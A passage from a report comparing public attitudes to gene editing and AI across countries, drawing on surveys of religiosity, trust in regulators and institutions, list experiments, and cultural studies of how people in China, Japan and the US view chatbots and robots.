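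Religious traditions also offer reasons in favour of treatment. In Jewish law, the duty to save life overrides most other commandments, and many rabbis don't give an embryo outside the womb the status of a fetus. Islamic teaching encourages people to seek cures. Many Muslim jurists hold that the soul enters the fetus 120 days after conception, and some say 40; either view leaves more room for work on early embryos. Buddhism has no creator god whose work could be violated by editing, although many Buddhists oppose destroying embryos because they object to killing. Even the Vatican, in a 2008 instruction on bioethics, accepted somatic gene therapy in principle, though it rejected germline therapy as it then stood.

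Funk and colleagues report that some Muslims whom Pew interviewed in Singapore and Malaysia approved of technologies that help women get pregnant, but only if the couple was married and used their own eggs and sperm. By that standard, editing a married couple's own embryo to avoid a disease might be more acceptable than using a donor's egg.

### Which of these reasons apply to AI

The objection that most clearly separates religious from secular views of gene editing is to the destruction of embryos, which building an AI system doesn't involve. AI also doesn't change the human body. Someone might still think that a machine that converses and reasons imitates something God gave only to humans, but this is an objection to how people regard AI more than to AI itself. A 2025 Vatican document on AI takes roughly this position. It describes technology as a way for people to cooperate with God in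 perfecting creation, but warns against letting AI take God's place.

Of the religious arguments about gene editing, the one about authority applies best to AI. People ask chatbots about right and wrong, grief and the meaning of life, questions they might once have taken to a priest or an imam. Religious leaders could see this as competition, but people who already accept guidance from a non-human source may find it easier to take advice from a machine. Religion is therefore a fairly clear guide to attitudes toward embryo editing, but not toward AI.

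### Believers and non-believers on gene editing

In the 2019–20 survey, Funk and colleagues found that people with no religious affiliation were more likely than Christians to approve of gene-editing research in ten of the 20 publics, including Canada, Australia and much of Western Europe. The gap was widest in the US, where 47% of the unaffiliated and 21% of Christians approved. Approval among the unaffiliated was not much above half in any of the ten.

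France, where the public was least favourable to this research, had no such gap. According to Christianity Today, 16% of Christians and 15% of the unaffiliated there approved, so Christian belief isn't the main reason the French are wary.

Acceptance of gene editing also varies with how important people consider their religion. Among Australians with a religion, a 57% majority of those who called it very important approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a disease present at birth, compared with 75% of those who called it unimportant.

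The 2018 American survey on editing babies' genes shows more clearly what religious people object to. Funk and Hefferon sorted respondents by religious commitment. Those with high commitment attended services at least weekly, prayed daily and called religion very important in their lives. The table shows the share of the most and least committed who thought each activity appropriate.

| Activity | High commitment | Low commitment | Gap |
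|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious disease at birth | 57% | 82% | 25 points |
| Lowering the risk of later disease | 46% | 73% | 27 points |
| Developing gene editing by testing on human embryos | 11% | 55% | 44 points |

The gap is much wider when the question mentions embryos, as one would expect if their moral status were the main concern. The differences by religious commitment also tended to persist after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, race and ethnicity.

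Concern about embryos can't be the whole explanation, though. In the 2019–20 survey, 27% of American Christians and 49% of unaffiliated Americans approved of research on cloning animals. That 22-point gap is nearly as wide as the one on gene-editing research, although cloning animals involves no human embryos. Some religious Americans may object to altering creation, or may trust this kind of science less.

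Obedience to church teaching does not explain the American figures well. The Catholic Church has one of the strictest official positions on embryos, yet 30% of American Catholics accepted embryo testing in 2018, compared with 11% of white evangelical Protestants. Acceptance was 31% among white Protestants from the more liberal "mainline" churches and 79% among atheists.

### Whether the link holds outside the United States

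Much of the psychological research on religion and science has used American participants. *Religious Americans Have Less Positive Attitudes Toward Science* (McPhetres, Jong and Zuckerman, 2020) tested whether the findings of this research hold elsewhere. The study began with nine American samples totalling 2,160 people, who answered questions about science and about how important religion was to them. More religious participants were consistently less interested in science and had less positive attitudes to it.

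The researchers then examined survey data from 66,438 people in 60 countries. On average, the link between religiosity and attitudes to science was still negative but small, and in some countries it was absent or positive. Finally, they put the questions from the American studies to 1,048 people in Brazil, the Czech Republic, the Philippines, South Africa and Sweden. *Religious People In U.S. Have More Negative Attitude Towards Science* (Warren, 2020) reports that more religious people had slightly more positive attitudes to science in all five countries. With only about 210 people per country, the results are weak evidence about any one country, but none resembled the American pattern.

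Chan (2018), in *Are the religious suspicious of science?*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 58,474 people in 52 countries. The paper covered five attitudes to science, including confidence in it, interest in scientific knowledge and views of its moral effects. In Western countries, more religious people were less favourable on all five. Elsewhere the results varied, except that religious people in every country were less inclined to trust science when it conflicted with religion. That question comes close to asking people how religious they are, so the answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a new medical treatment.

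The two studies therefore conflict on whether the US is typical of the West. Pew's results on gene editing fit Chan's conclusion better, since Christians were also more cautious than the religiously unaffiliated in several other Western countries. But the gap was widest in the US, perhaps partly because of politics. *Crusading for Moral Authority* (2020) finds that Americans who want Christianity to be their country's established religion are more sceptical of science, even compared with people of similar religious and political views.

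It is also unclear how religious Americans feel about science. Ellwood (2020) reports in *Study suggests religious belief does not conflict with interest in science* that McPhetres told PsyPost they don't dislike science but are less interested in it. In a 2008 national survey, however, Johnson, Scheitle and Ecklund found that religious Americans were as interested in science as others and knew as much about it, but had less confidence in it. Their result probably describes Americans better, because the nine samples that McPhetres and his colleagues used were not representative. If so, teaching religious people more science might do little to change their minds.

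Attitudes to science in general may not predict attitudes to a particular technology. *Science Skepticism Across 24 Countries* (Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues) surveyed 5,973 people about several scientific subjects, including evolution and GM food. It measured religious orthodoxy with statements such as "Religion is the one thing that gives meaning to life in all its aspects". Each additional point of orthodoxy on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.36 points more doubt about evolution, also on a seven-point scale. The figure for doubt about the safety of GM food was only 0.05, which was of borderline statistical significance.

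People who cared more about moral purity, such as whether an act was unnatural, were more sceptical of GM food, by 0.17 per point. The researchers held these views constant when they estimated the effect of orthodoxy, so their estimate would exclude any influence that religion has through them. But non-religious people can also find genetic modification unnatural, which may be why a secular country such as France is so wary of it. French participants were the most sceptical of GM food among the 24 countries in Rutjens and colleagues' sample, which was not random.

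### Studies of religion and AI

Fewer researchers have studied religion and AI, and their results are mixed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Participants rated how religious they were from 1 to 7, and how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, such as election fakes and robots caring for the elderly. Each additional point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern on a seven-point scale, so the most religious people were about half a point more concerned than the least religious. The difference in concern between women and men was about a quarter of a point.

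Religiosity was almost unrelated to support for developing AI further, or to the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks. Religious Americans seem to worry somewhat more about particular uses without being more opposed to the technology. However, Palm and colleagues held trust in science constant, so they could have missed any effect religion has by lowering that trust.

Studies have linked students' religiosity to both fear of AI and trust in it. Kozak and Fel (2024) found that strongly religious students in Poland were more prone to fear AI than other students. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, found that more religious students expressed more trust in AI. Both findings can be true, because a person can trust a chatbot's answers and still fear what AI will do to society. Neither study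 provides much evidence about older or less educated believers.

Two lines of research used experiments, which can show cause and effect better than surveys. Karataş and Cutright (2023) prompted some participants to think about God, then offered participants recommendations from a person or an AI system on matters ranging from films to dental treatment. Across eight experiments with about 2,500 participants, those who had thought about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. The researchers suggest this is because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes.

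This evidence concerns delegation acceptance, the willingness to let a system decide, and is of little use for judging whether believers think AI is good for society. A brief reminder of God may also affect people differently from a lifetime of religious practice. Warren reports that McPhetres and his colleagues used such reminders in their American studies of attitudes to science and found no effect.

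Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, tested whether AI affects religion. They randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in either AI or other sciences, matched by subject. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction. The researchers think this is because AI, like God, seems less bound by the laws of nature than chemistry or medicine does. They also found that religion had declined more in countries and regions with more exposure to robots and AI.

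If automation makes people less religious, a country may be secular partly because it has adopted a lot of automation. South Korea, for example, has more industrial robots per worker than any other country. In that case, a link between secular publics and favourable views of AI would not show that losing religion makes people like AI. However, the experimental evidence for automation's effect on religion covers only a short-term change, and religion was declining in Western Europe long before AI was common there.

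### How religious countries can be keen on AI

Religious people can be more cautious about AI than non-religious people in every country, even when the more religious countries are more favourable to it. The table shows the share of people who accept AI in two invented countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Religious share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Acceptance among religious people | 60% | 30% |
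| Acceptance among everyone else | 75% | 45% |
| Acceptance in the whole country | 63% | 42% |

The national figure is the average for religious and nonreligious people, weighted by the size of each group. For country A, this is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 75 = 63%, and for country B it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 45 = 42%. Religious people are 15 points less accepting in both countries, yet the more religious country is 21 points more accepting overall. Concluding from the national figures that religion makes people more accepting of AI would be an ecological fallacy.

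Pooling respondents across countries can also obscure how religious and nonreligious people differ. If a survey interviewed 1,000 people in each country and pooled them, 54% of the religious and 51% of the others would accept AI. Religious people would look more accepting only because most of them live in country A. Within each country, they would be 15 points less accepting.

In this example, country A's larger share of religious people narrows the gap between the countries by nine points. If only 20% of people in country A were religious and each group kept its views, acceptance there would be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 75 = 72%, rather than 63%. Something else, perhaps faster economic growth, a younger population or greater trust in government, raises acceptance in country A by 30 points among religious and non-religious people alike. Subtracting the nine points leaves the gap of 21 points.

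Real surveys contain a similar reversal. Nisbet and Nisbet, in *The Public Face of Science Across the World*, analysed World Values Survey answers from 81,000 people in 54 countries, collected between 2010 and 2014. They measured science optimism, the belief that science and technology make the world better. Of the 19 most optimistic countries, 17 were Muslim-majority or former Soviet bloc countries. Yet across the survey, more devout people were less optimistic, after the researchers allowed for wealth, education and many other differences.

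The researchers also measured reservations about science, such as the belief that it breaks down ideas of right and wrong. More devout people had more of these reservations, while people in Muslim-majority countries had fewer, and the two links were about equally strong. One of these questions was whether people depend too much on science and not enough on faith, and devout people are likely to agree with that almost by definition. The reversal in optimism is more convincing because the questions about optimism don't mention faith.

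Devout people in rich countries had the strongest reservations. Nisbet and Nisbet suggest that where science still offers a way out of poverty, believers are more willing to accept its moral drawbacks. This would help explain why researchers find the clearest conflict between religion and science in the US and Western Europe. It also means religion and economic development are not entirely separate explanations.

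Chan found that countries where most people have no religion were more favourable to science, so not every result shows a reversal. The two studies used the same wave of the survey, so the difference must come from their methods. Secular publics are likely to score well on two of Chan's five measures, those on conflicts with religion and on morality.

Pew's 2019–20 survey allows a rough test of whether more religious countries are warier of gene editing and AI. Among non-Muslims, the share who pray at least once a day ranged from 72% in Brazil and 65% in India to 9% in Sweden and 7% in the Czech Republic. Pew asked Muslims a different question about prayer, so the comparison leaves out Malaysia, where they are the majority. Across the other 19 publics, the rank correlation of daily prayer is 0.17 with approval of gene-editing research, 0.08 with approval of gene editing to treat a baby's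 disease, and 0.27 with the view that AI is good for society. Chance could easily produce all three, and all are positive, whereas one would expect negative correlations if religion made countries wary. Prayer is a better measure of devotion for Christians than for Buddhists, so the test is less reliable in East Asia.

Even where religion clearly divides people, it can explain only modest national differences. In the United States, Christians are 26 points less favourable to gene-editing research than religiously unaffiliated people. If that gap existed everywhere, a country with 30 percentage points more Christians than another, and 30 points fewer unaffiliated people, would be about eight points less favourable. India is 40 points more favourable than France, although it is far more religious.

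Which religion people follow could matter more than how devout they are. In Malaysia, 44% of Buddhists approved of gene-editing research, compared with 29% of all Malaysians. Buddhists in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were also closely divided, while Christians in most places disapproved. This may partly explain why East Asia is relatively open to gene editing, though not why Japan is wary of it.

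People of the same faith hold very different views in different countries. In India, 57% of Hindus and 59% of Muslims approved of gene-editing research. About half or more of Hindus and Muslims in Singapore, and of Muslims in Russia, called it a misuse of technology. Religion is still a good explanation for why some people in Western countries oppose embryo research, but whatever makes Indians unusually favourable to gene-editing research affects Hindus and Muslims alike.

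## Trust in institutions

In spring 2025, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the 25 countries surveyed, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. The median was 55%, and the lowest share was 22%, in Greece.

Institutional trust is confidence that bodies such as governments, companies or scientific institutions act competently and honestly. Few people can check how an AI system reaches a decision or whether an edited gene is safe. The rest must rely on those who can, so their view of a technology may depend on how much they trust the organisations behind it.

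### Two opposite effects of distrust

Flanders and Nungsari distinguish two ways trust could matter. In what they call the stewardship pathway, people accept a technology because they trust those who govern it. A patient may agree to gene therapy because she believes the drug regulator would have rejected a dangerous treatment. In the substitution pathway, people welcome a technology because they distrust the people it would replace. Someone who expects a tax inspector to ask for a bribe may prefer a computer program.

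Distrust should therefore lower acceptance when people distrust the institutions that regulate a technology (stewardship) and raise it when the technology would replace officials they distrust (substitution). Both mechanisms can affect the same person, who may trust the ministry that writes the rules for AI but not the local official whose job AI would take over. Substitution matters little for gene editing, since an edited gene doesn't take over anyone's decisions.

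The most direct evidence for substitution comes from Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* The study's 676 American participants were told that they were helping to test a system for moderating social media. Each saw a post that the system had or had not flagged as hate speech or suicidal thinking, and learned whether AI, a human or both had made the decision. People who distrusted other people trusted the AI's decisions more, apparently because they saw machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Experienced users of technology trusted the AI less, because they thought machines miss the nuances of language.

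The researchers randomly assigned who made the decision but couldn't assign distrust, so people who distrust others may also differ in other ways that affect their view of AI. *When AI moderates online content*, which reports an experiment with the same number of participants, found that people overall trusted AI moderation as much as human moderation. Moderation is also a narrow case of letting AI make decisions, in which the human alternative is a stranger at a social media company.

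Some people may trust AI as a substitute for people they distrust. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, an average of 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, compared with 45% who trusted other people not to. Comparisons between countries can also seem to support this idea. In the World Values Survey, fewer than one in ten people in Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines say that most people can be trusted, compared with more than six in ten in Sweden, and Ipsos finds much more excitement about AI in Southeast Asia and Latin America than in Europe.

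Within countries, however, the link is reversed. Flanders and Nungsari found that people who consider others trustworthy were more likely to think AI is good for humanity, as were people with confidence in business. They also cite Schepman and Rodway (2023), who linked positive attitudes to AI with general trust, and negative ones with distrust of companies. Substitution may well explain why someone prefers a program to a particular official, but it doesn't seem to explain why whole publics judge AI favourably.

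### Trust in one's own country to regulate AI

If stewardship matters, people should be less worried in countries where they trust their regulators. The table shows nine of the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey. The last two columns give trust among people mainly concerned about AI and among those mainly excited about it.

| Country | Mainly concerned about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust among the concerned | Trust among the excited |
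|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 89% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Israel | 21% | 72% | 64% | 88% |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | 56% | 78% |
| Australia | 49% | 65% | 55% | 81% |
| Canada | 45% | 64% | 60% | 79% |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 32% | 52% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 27% | 57% |
| Greece | 47% | 22% | 16% | 51% |

Across all 25 countries, the rank correlation between concern and trust is −0.44, so more trusting publics tend to be less concerned. Chance alone would seldom produce a correlation that strong. It weakens to −0.38 without India, but is still the opposite of what substitution predicts for trust in government. The four least trusting publics, those of Greece, Argentina, Brazil and Italy, were all more concerned than the median public.

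Ipsos' results fit this pattern at the extremes. On average, 54% of people in its 2025 survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that the share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, where people are positive about AI in online surveys. In the United States it was 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed.

Pew put American trust higher, at 44%, with 47% distrustful. It asked about the country rather than the government, so the answers may also reflect patriotism or trust in courts and agencies that outlast a president. When Pew asked Americans about the government in 2026, 67% distrusted it to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Distrust may have grown between the two surveys, but the wording probably explains part of the difference.

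Trust and enthusiasm are also linked within many countries. In 19 of the 25, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. The gap was widest in Greece, at 35 percentage points, and narrowest in Indonesia, at 12. Pew couldn't make the comparison in the United States because it asked the two questions in separate surveys there. India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey showed no clear difference. All five are middle-income, and in each at least a quarter of people had heard nothing about AI, so many respondents there may not have connected the two questions.

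Flanders and Nungsari found a less consistent link between trust and support for AI. They measured institutional legitimacy, which combines confidence in institutions with a belief that they are honest, and sorted respondents into 11 groups with similar values. One group of secular individualists had relatively little confidence in institutions but the most favourable view of AI, with 62% calling it good for humanity, compared with 56% in a group that trusted institutions and actively joined associations. Yet among the secular individualists, those who thought institutions more legitimate were also more favourable to AI, so low trust does not explain the group's support for it.

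The kind of institution also matters. When the researchers' predictive model accounted for people's other answers, more confidence in the government than others in the same country sometimes predicted a less favourable view of AI, while confidence in business still predicted a favourable one. A person who relies on the state to protect workers might reasonably see AI as a threat to that protection.

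### Why trusting countries can still worry

Australia and Canada are the clearest exceptions. About two-thirds of people in each trust their country to regulate AI, but nearly half are mainly concerned about AI. Among concerned Australians, 55% trust their country to regulate it, a larger share than among Greeks who are excited about AI.

Pew's figures give an estimate of how much concern would fall if trust rose. In Australia, 49% of people were mainly concerned, and 55% of those trusted their country, so about 27% of the public was both concerned and trusting. Since 65% of all Australians trusted their country, about 41% of trusting Australians were mainly concerned, compared with about 63% of everyone else. If trust caused that whole difference and every Australian came to trust their country, concern would fall from 49% to about 41%, which is still above the 25-country median of 34%.

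Raising trust could lower concern more in a country where trust is low. By the same calculation, about 34% of trusting Greeks and 51% of other Greeks were mainly concerned, a gap of 17 points. Raising trust in Greece from 22% to Germany's 70% would therefore lower concern by about eight points (0.48 × 17). The difference in concern between the two countries is 18 points, so trust could explain less than half of it.

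Australians and Canadians may also worry because their own regulators have limited power over AI. The most widely used chatbots there come from American companies, and only 30% of Australians trusted the US to regulate AI. Across the 24 other countries, concern tended to be higher where trust in the US as a regulator was lower (rank correlation −0.50). This correlation was slightly stronger than the one between concern and trust in people's own country to regulate AI.

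Figures on trust in companies point the same way for Canada. They come from an annual survey by Edelman, an American public relations firm that sells advice on how organisations can gain trust. In the latest survey, 75% of Canadians trusted companies based in Canada, compared with an average of 44% for foreign ones (Edelman, 2026). That was the widest gap of the eight countries shown, and Brazil's was the narrowest, at 60% and 53%. But Germans and Japanese trusted foreign companies less than Canadians did, at 34% and 29%, and are less concerned about AI, so dependence on foreign technology can't be a general explanation.

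South Korea and Japan are a different kind of exception, because people there worry little about AI even though they don't trust their country unusually much. In Japan, 21% are unsure whether to trust their country, a higher share than in most countries. They may not think of AI as a matter for regulators, or may expect companies to behave well without regulation.

### Trusting AI and trusting the people behind it

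Some of the best-known studies of trust measure trust in AI itself. The largest is by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for it and sells AI-related services. The university's researchers say they worked independently. The survey covered 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI systems and 65% accepted the use of AI, compared with 57% and 84% in emerging economies.

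In advanced economies, at least 26% of people accepted AI without trusting it, and in emerging economies at least 27% did. Across all the countries, people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. This may be why people who use a chatbot daily can still say they don't trust AI. Since 70% thought regulation was necessary but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate, many of those who accept AI probably do so expecting stronger rules to follow.

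In a five-country poll by Edelman (2025), 54% of Chinese respondents said they embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it. In Brazil, 35% embraced it and 24% rejected it. More respondents rejected it than embraced it in the United Kingdom (46% and 18%), the United States (49% and 17%) and Germany (42% and 16%). Trust in AI was 87% in China, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in the UK and 32% in the US, according to Telum Media.

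Fortune (2025) reports that in the three rich countries, the poll linked acceptance of AI to trust in it, with attitudes differing by an average of about 100 points between people who distrust AI and people who trust it. This is weak evidence that trust causes acceptance, because "Do you trust AI?" and "Do you embrace AI?" are nearly the same question, and anyone with a favourable view is likely to say yes to both. The same objection applies to the Melbourne study's finding that emerging economies are both more trusting and more accepting. Questions about trust in governments or companies are a better test because people can answer them without thinking about AI.

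On that test, Edelman's general index of trust in institutions is consistent with stewardship. In 2026 it averaged 66 in developing countries and 49 in developed ones, and enthusiasm for AI divides countries in roughly the same way. But any other characteristic that separates richer from poorer countries would match that divide equally well. Changes over time are a stricter test, but so far they provide little evidence. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that worldwide trust in technology companies fell by three percentage points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, though it rose in China. Ipsos found little change in attitudes to AI over about the same period.

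Americans distrust AI companies less than they distrust their federal government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), from a commercial polling firm, compares how far Americans trust various organisations to use AI responsibly. Distrust exceeded trust by 14 points for AI companies, 18 for large technology companies, 22 for news organisations, and a still wider margin for the federal government. Relying on a survey that asked only about the government would therefore overstate how much Americans distrust AI developers.

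### Scientists and gene technology

People tend to think well of scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports an online survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Its 12 questions covered whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other views. The average score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average indicated low trust. As with AI, people rated ability more highly than motives. Of those surveyed, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 42% thought scientists pay attention to other people's views.

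Trust in scientists doesn't distinguish countries where the public worries about AI from those where it doesn't. Indians had one of the highest average levels of trust, but Australians and Americans were also well above the overall mean. The national averages are uncertain because the scale failed the tests of measurement invariance that would justify comparing them, so a gap between two countries may partly reflect differences in translation.

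Trust in scientists may matter more for gene technology than for AI, because most people encounter gene technology through doctors and researchers rather than an app. The evidence is mostly older and concerns GM organisms. In 2003 Susanna Priest, Heinz Bonfadelli and Maria Rusanen compared support for biotechnology in the United States and European countries. The best predictor of support was a "trust gap", or how much more people trusted the scientists and companies promoting biotechnology than the environmental and consumer groups criticising it. The gap explained national differences better than education or scientific knowledge did. This makes sense because equal trust in both sides gives people no reason to prefer either when their advice conflicts.

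High trust in scientists may not lead to support for gene editing or AI. If people in a country trust scientists and Greenpeace equally, they will find a warning from one as believable as a reassurance from the other. For AI, some of the best-known warnings come from the scientists and executives who build it, so trusting them could make a person more worried.

Pew's 2019–20 survey of 20 publics gives mixed evidence on whether trust in scientists goes with approval of human gene-editing research. Indians were the most likely to report a lot of trust in scientists and the most favourable to the research. But South Koreans ranked second in approval while being among the least likely to report a lot of trust, which may partly reflect a reluctance to give strong answers. Cologna and colleagues found that Russians had relatively low trust in scientists, and GM food is unusually unpopular in Russia,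 yet Russians' approval of gene-editing research was close to the median.

### Whether trust comes first

People could also trust regulators because they already like the technology. Someone who expects AI to turn out well has little reason to think the government will fail to control it, while someone who expects disaster may conclude that no regulator can control it.

Researchers have also debated whether trust leads people to accept GM food or acceptance leads them to trust its regulators. In 2000, Michael Siegrist used Swiss survey data to argue that trust in the people using gene technology makes its benefits look larger and its risks smaller, which then determines whether people accept it. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005) compared this explanation with the reverse in British data and concluded that trust in regulators was more a result of how acceptable people found GM food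 than a cause of it. Both studies surveyed people only once, so neither could show whether trust or acceptance changed first.

Pew's results on AI hint that people's attitudes to AI may shape their trust in regulators, rather than the reverse. People who were mainly excited about AI tended to place more trust in both their own country's regulators and foreign ones. A generally favourable outlook is more likely to produce that pattern than a judgement about the quality of national rules.

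Changes of government are more informative, because they change who is in charge of the technology but not the technology itself. In most of the countries Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. Concern about AI has also shifted with the party in power. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI while Joe Biden was president, but by 2026 Democrats were more concerned.

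The reversal suggests that who governs affects how people feel about AI, as the stewardship explanation predicts. It isn't conclusive, because Trump also promoted AI enthusiastically, and Republicans may have been influenced more by his opinion of the technology than by confidence in his regulators. The effect is also modest, since the parties differ by 18 points in trust but only seven points in concern.

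### Distrust that people hide

Trust figures from authoritarian states may also be too high, because people may be afraid to tell a stranger that they distrust the government. Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their distrust. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can then compare this with the share who say they trust the government when asked directly.

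In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported four list experiments from an online survey in China. Support for the political system was about 25 percentage points lower in these experiments than in direct answers. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% in list experiments.

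These estimates have large margins of error because the method compares two averages that both vary by chance. With 500 people in each group, the result could easily be ten points too high or too low. Lists can also exaggerate hidden distrust. Timothy Frye and colleagues used them in Russia between 2020 and 2022 and found support for Vladimir Putin 10 to 20 points lower than in ordinary polls. But their lists also underestimated the figures for harmless statements, perhaps because people count carelessly when a list gets longer. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

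The experiments measured support for leaders and regimes, and saying that AI makes one nervous is surely less risky than criticising the Communist Party. But the Chinese government promotes AI, so some respondents may treat enthusiasm as the safe answer. Subtracting 25 points would lower the share of Chinese people in Ipsos' survey who are excited about AI from 83% to 58%, still more than twice Canada's 26%. The same correction would lower China's trust in AI in Edelman's survey to 62%, compared with 39% in Germany. Fear alone is therefore unlikely to explain China's enthusiasm, although both surveys used online panels, which may still overstate it.

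## National culture, news coverage and government messages

Besides income, religion and trust, two other factors might explain China's enthusiasm for AI. One is culture, meaning the ideas and habits people pick up from the society around them. Chinese culture may lead people to think differently about machines and how people relate to them. The other is that Chinese people may have heard more positive messages about AI from news organisations, political parties and governments.

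### Control over AI and connection with it

Cultural psychologists distinguish two models of the self. In the independent model, a person is separate from others and changes their surroundings to suit their own goals. In the interdependent model, a person is part of a web of relationships and adjusts to what others and the situation require. Earlier research found the independent model more common among European Americans and the interdependent one more common in China, with African Americans drawing on both. People who hold the independent model would probably want AI to stay under their control, while those who hold the interdependent one may not mind being influenced by it.

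In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Each participant read about one future use of AI, such as running a home or monitoring wildlife, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it. European Americans averaged 4.21 for control and 2.61 for connection. Chinese participants averaged 3.72 and 3.81, so they also wanted control but valued connection about as much.

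Participants also chose their ideal AI from each of nine pairs of descriptions. For four of these pairs, the table shows the share who chose the more active version.

| Ideal AI | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

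Group membership accounted for 33% of the variation in people's total scores on the nine choices, but only 5% of the variation in how important control was to them. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. The samples were small, though, and 70% of the Chinese participants were men.

In a pilot study, Ge and colleagues confirmed that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to want the environment to influence the person. But they didn't ask that question in the main study, so they couldn't check whether the individuals who held this view were the ones who wanted an active AI. Assuming that they were would risk the ecological fallacy. And someone who would like AI to have feelings may still think that AI is bad for society.

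### Whether machines can have minds

Psychologists in Canada came closer to closing that gap by measuring beliefs and attitudes in the same people. They asked 984 adults in the United States, China and Japan how much they would enjoy a conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. All three groups preferred the friend, but Chinese participants expected to enjoy the chatbot more than the stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Chinese and Japanese participants were also more likely than Americans to attribute human qualities such as consciousness to technology. This tendency accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment, even after the researchers allowed for people's exposure to advanced technology.

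Enjoying conversations with chatbots may lead people to see minds in them, rather than the other way around. The Japanese results were also less clear than the Chinese ones. Participants read about someone who had bonded with either a chatbot or another person. American and Japanese participants approved less of the bond with the chatbot, by similar amounts, while Chinese participants approved of both about equally.

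Social media posts fit this picture of China. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, an analysis of about one million posts, found that Chinese users generally expressed positive emotions about chatbots and voice assistants and treated them as a source of pleasure. Americans were more ambivalent and wrote more about what the systems could do.

### Japanese tradition and robots

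A popular explanation of Japanese attitudes to robots starts with Shinto, in which divinity can live in mountains, seas and flowers. If objects can have spirits, a robot is another part of the world. Christianity, by contrast, places humans above everything else on earth, so a humanlike machine threatens their special position. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) set out this argument in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* and note that more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. They acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

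It isn't clear that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. Yam and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison in which Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. In another experiment, Americans reported feeling more comfortable with humanlike robots than Japanese people did (*Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan*, 2017).

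*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports three online experiments with a total of almost 1,200 American and Japanese participants. In the second, each person saw one picture and rated how creepy or unnerving an encounter would be. The table shows the average ratings, reversed so that 10 means most comfortable.

| Picture | Americans | Japanese |
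|---|---|---|
| A woman | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a simple home robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, a robot made to look like her | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Japanese participants were clearly more comfortable than Americans with the two humanlike robots, but not with Kuri. In the first experiment, they were less comfortable than Americans with both simple robots they saw.

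The order of the four pictures was the same in both countries, and the Japanese averages were closer together. The East Asian tendency to choose middle answers could produce this pattern even if people in the two countries felt the same. The third experiment is harder to explain that way. Castelo and Sarvary told some participants that a robot called Pepper could understand and express emotions, and told others that it couldn't. Being told that it could lowered Americans' comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 but raised that of the Japanese from 5.02 to 5.64, although the increase was borderline statistically significant. The Japanese were still no more comfortable with the emotional Pepper than the Americans were.

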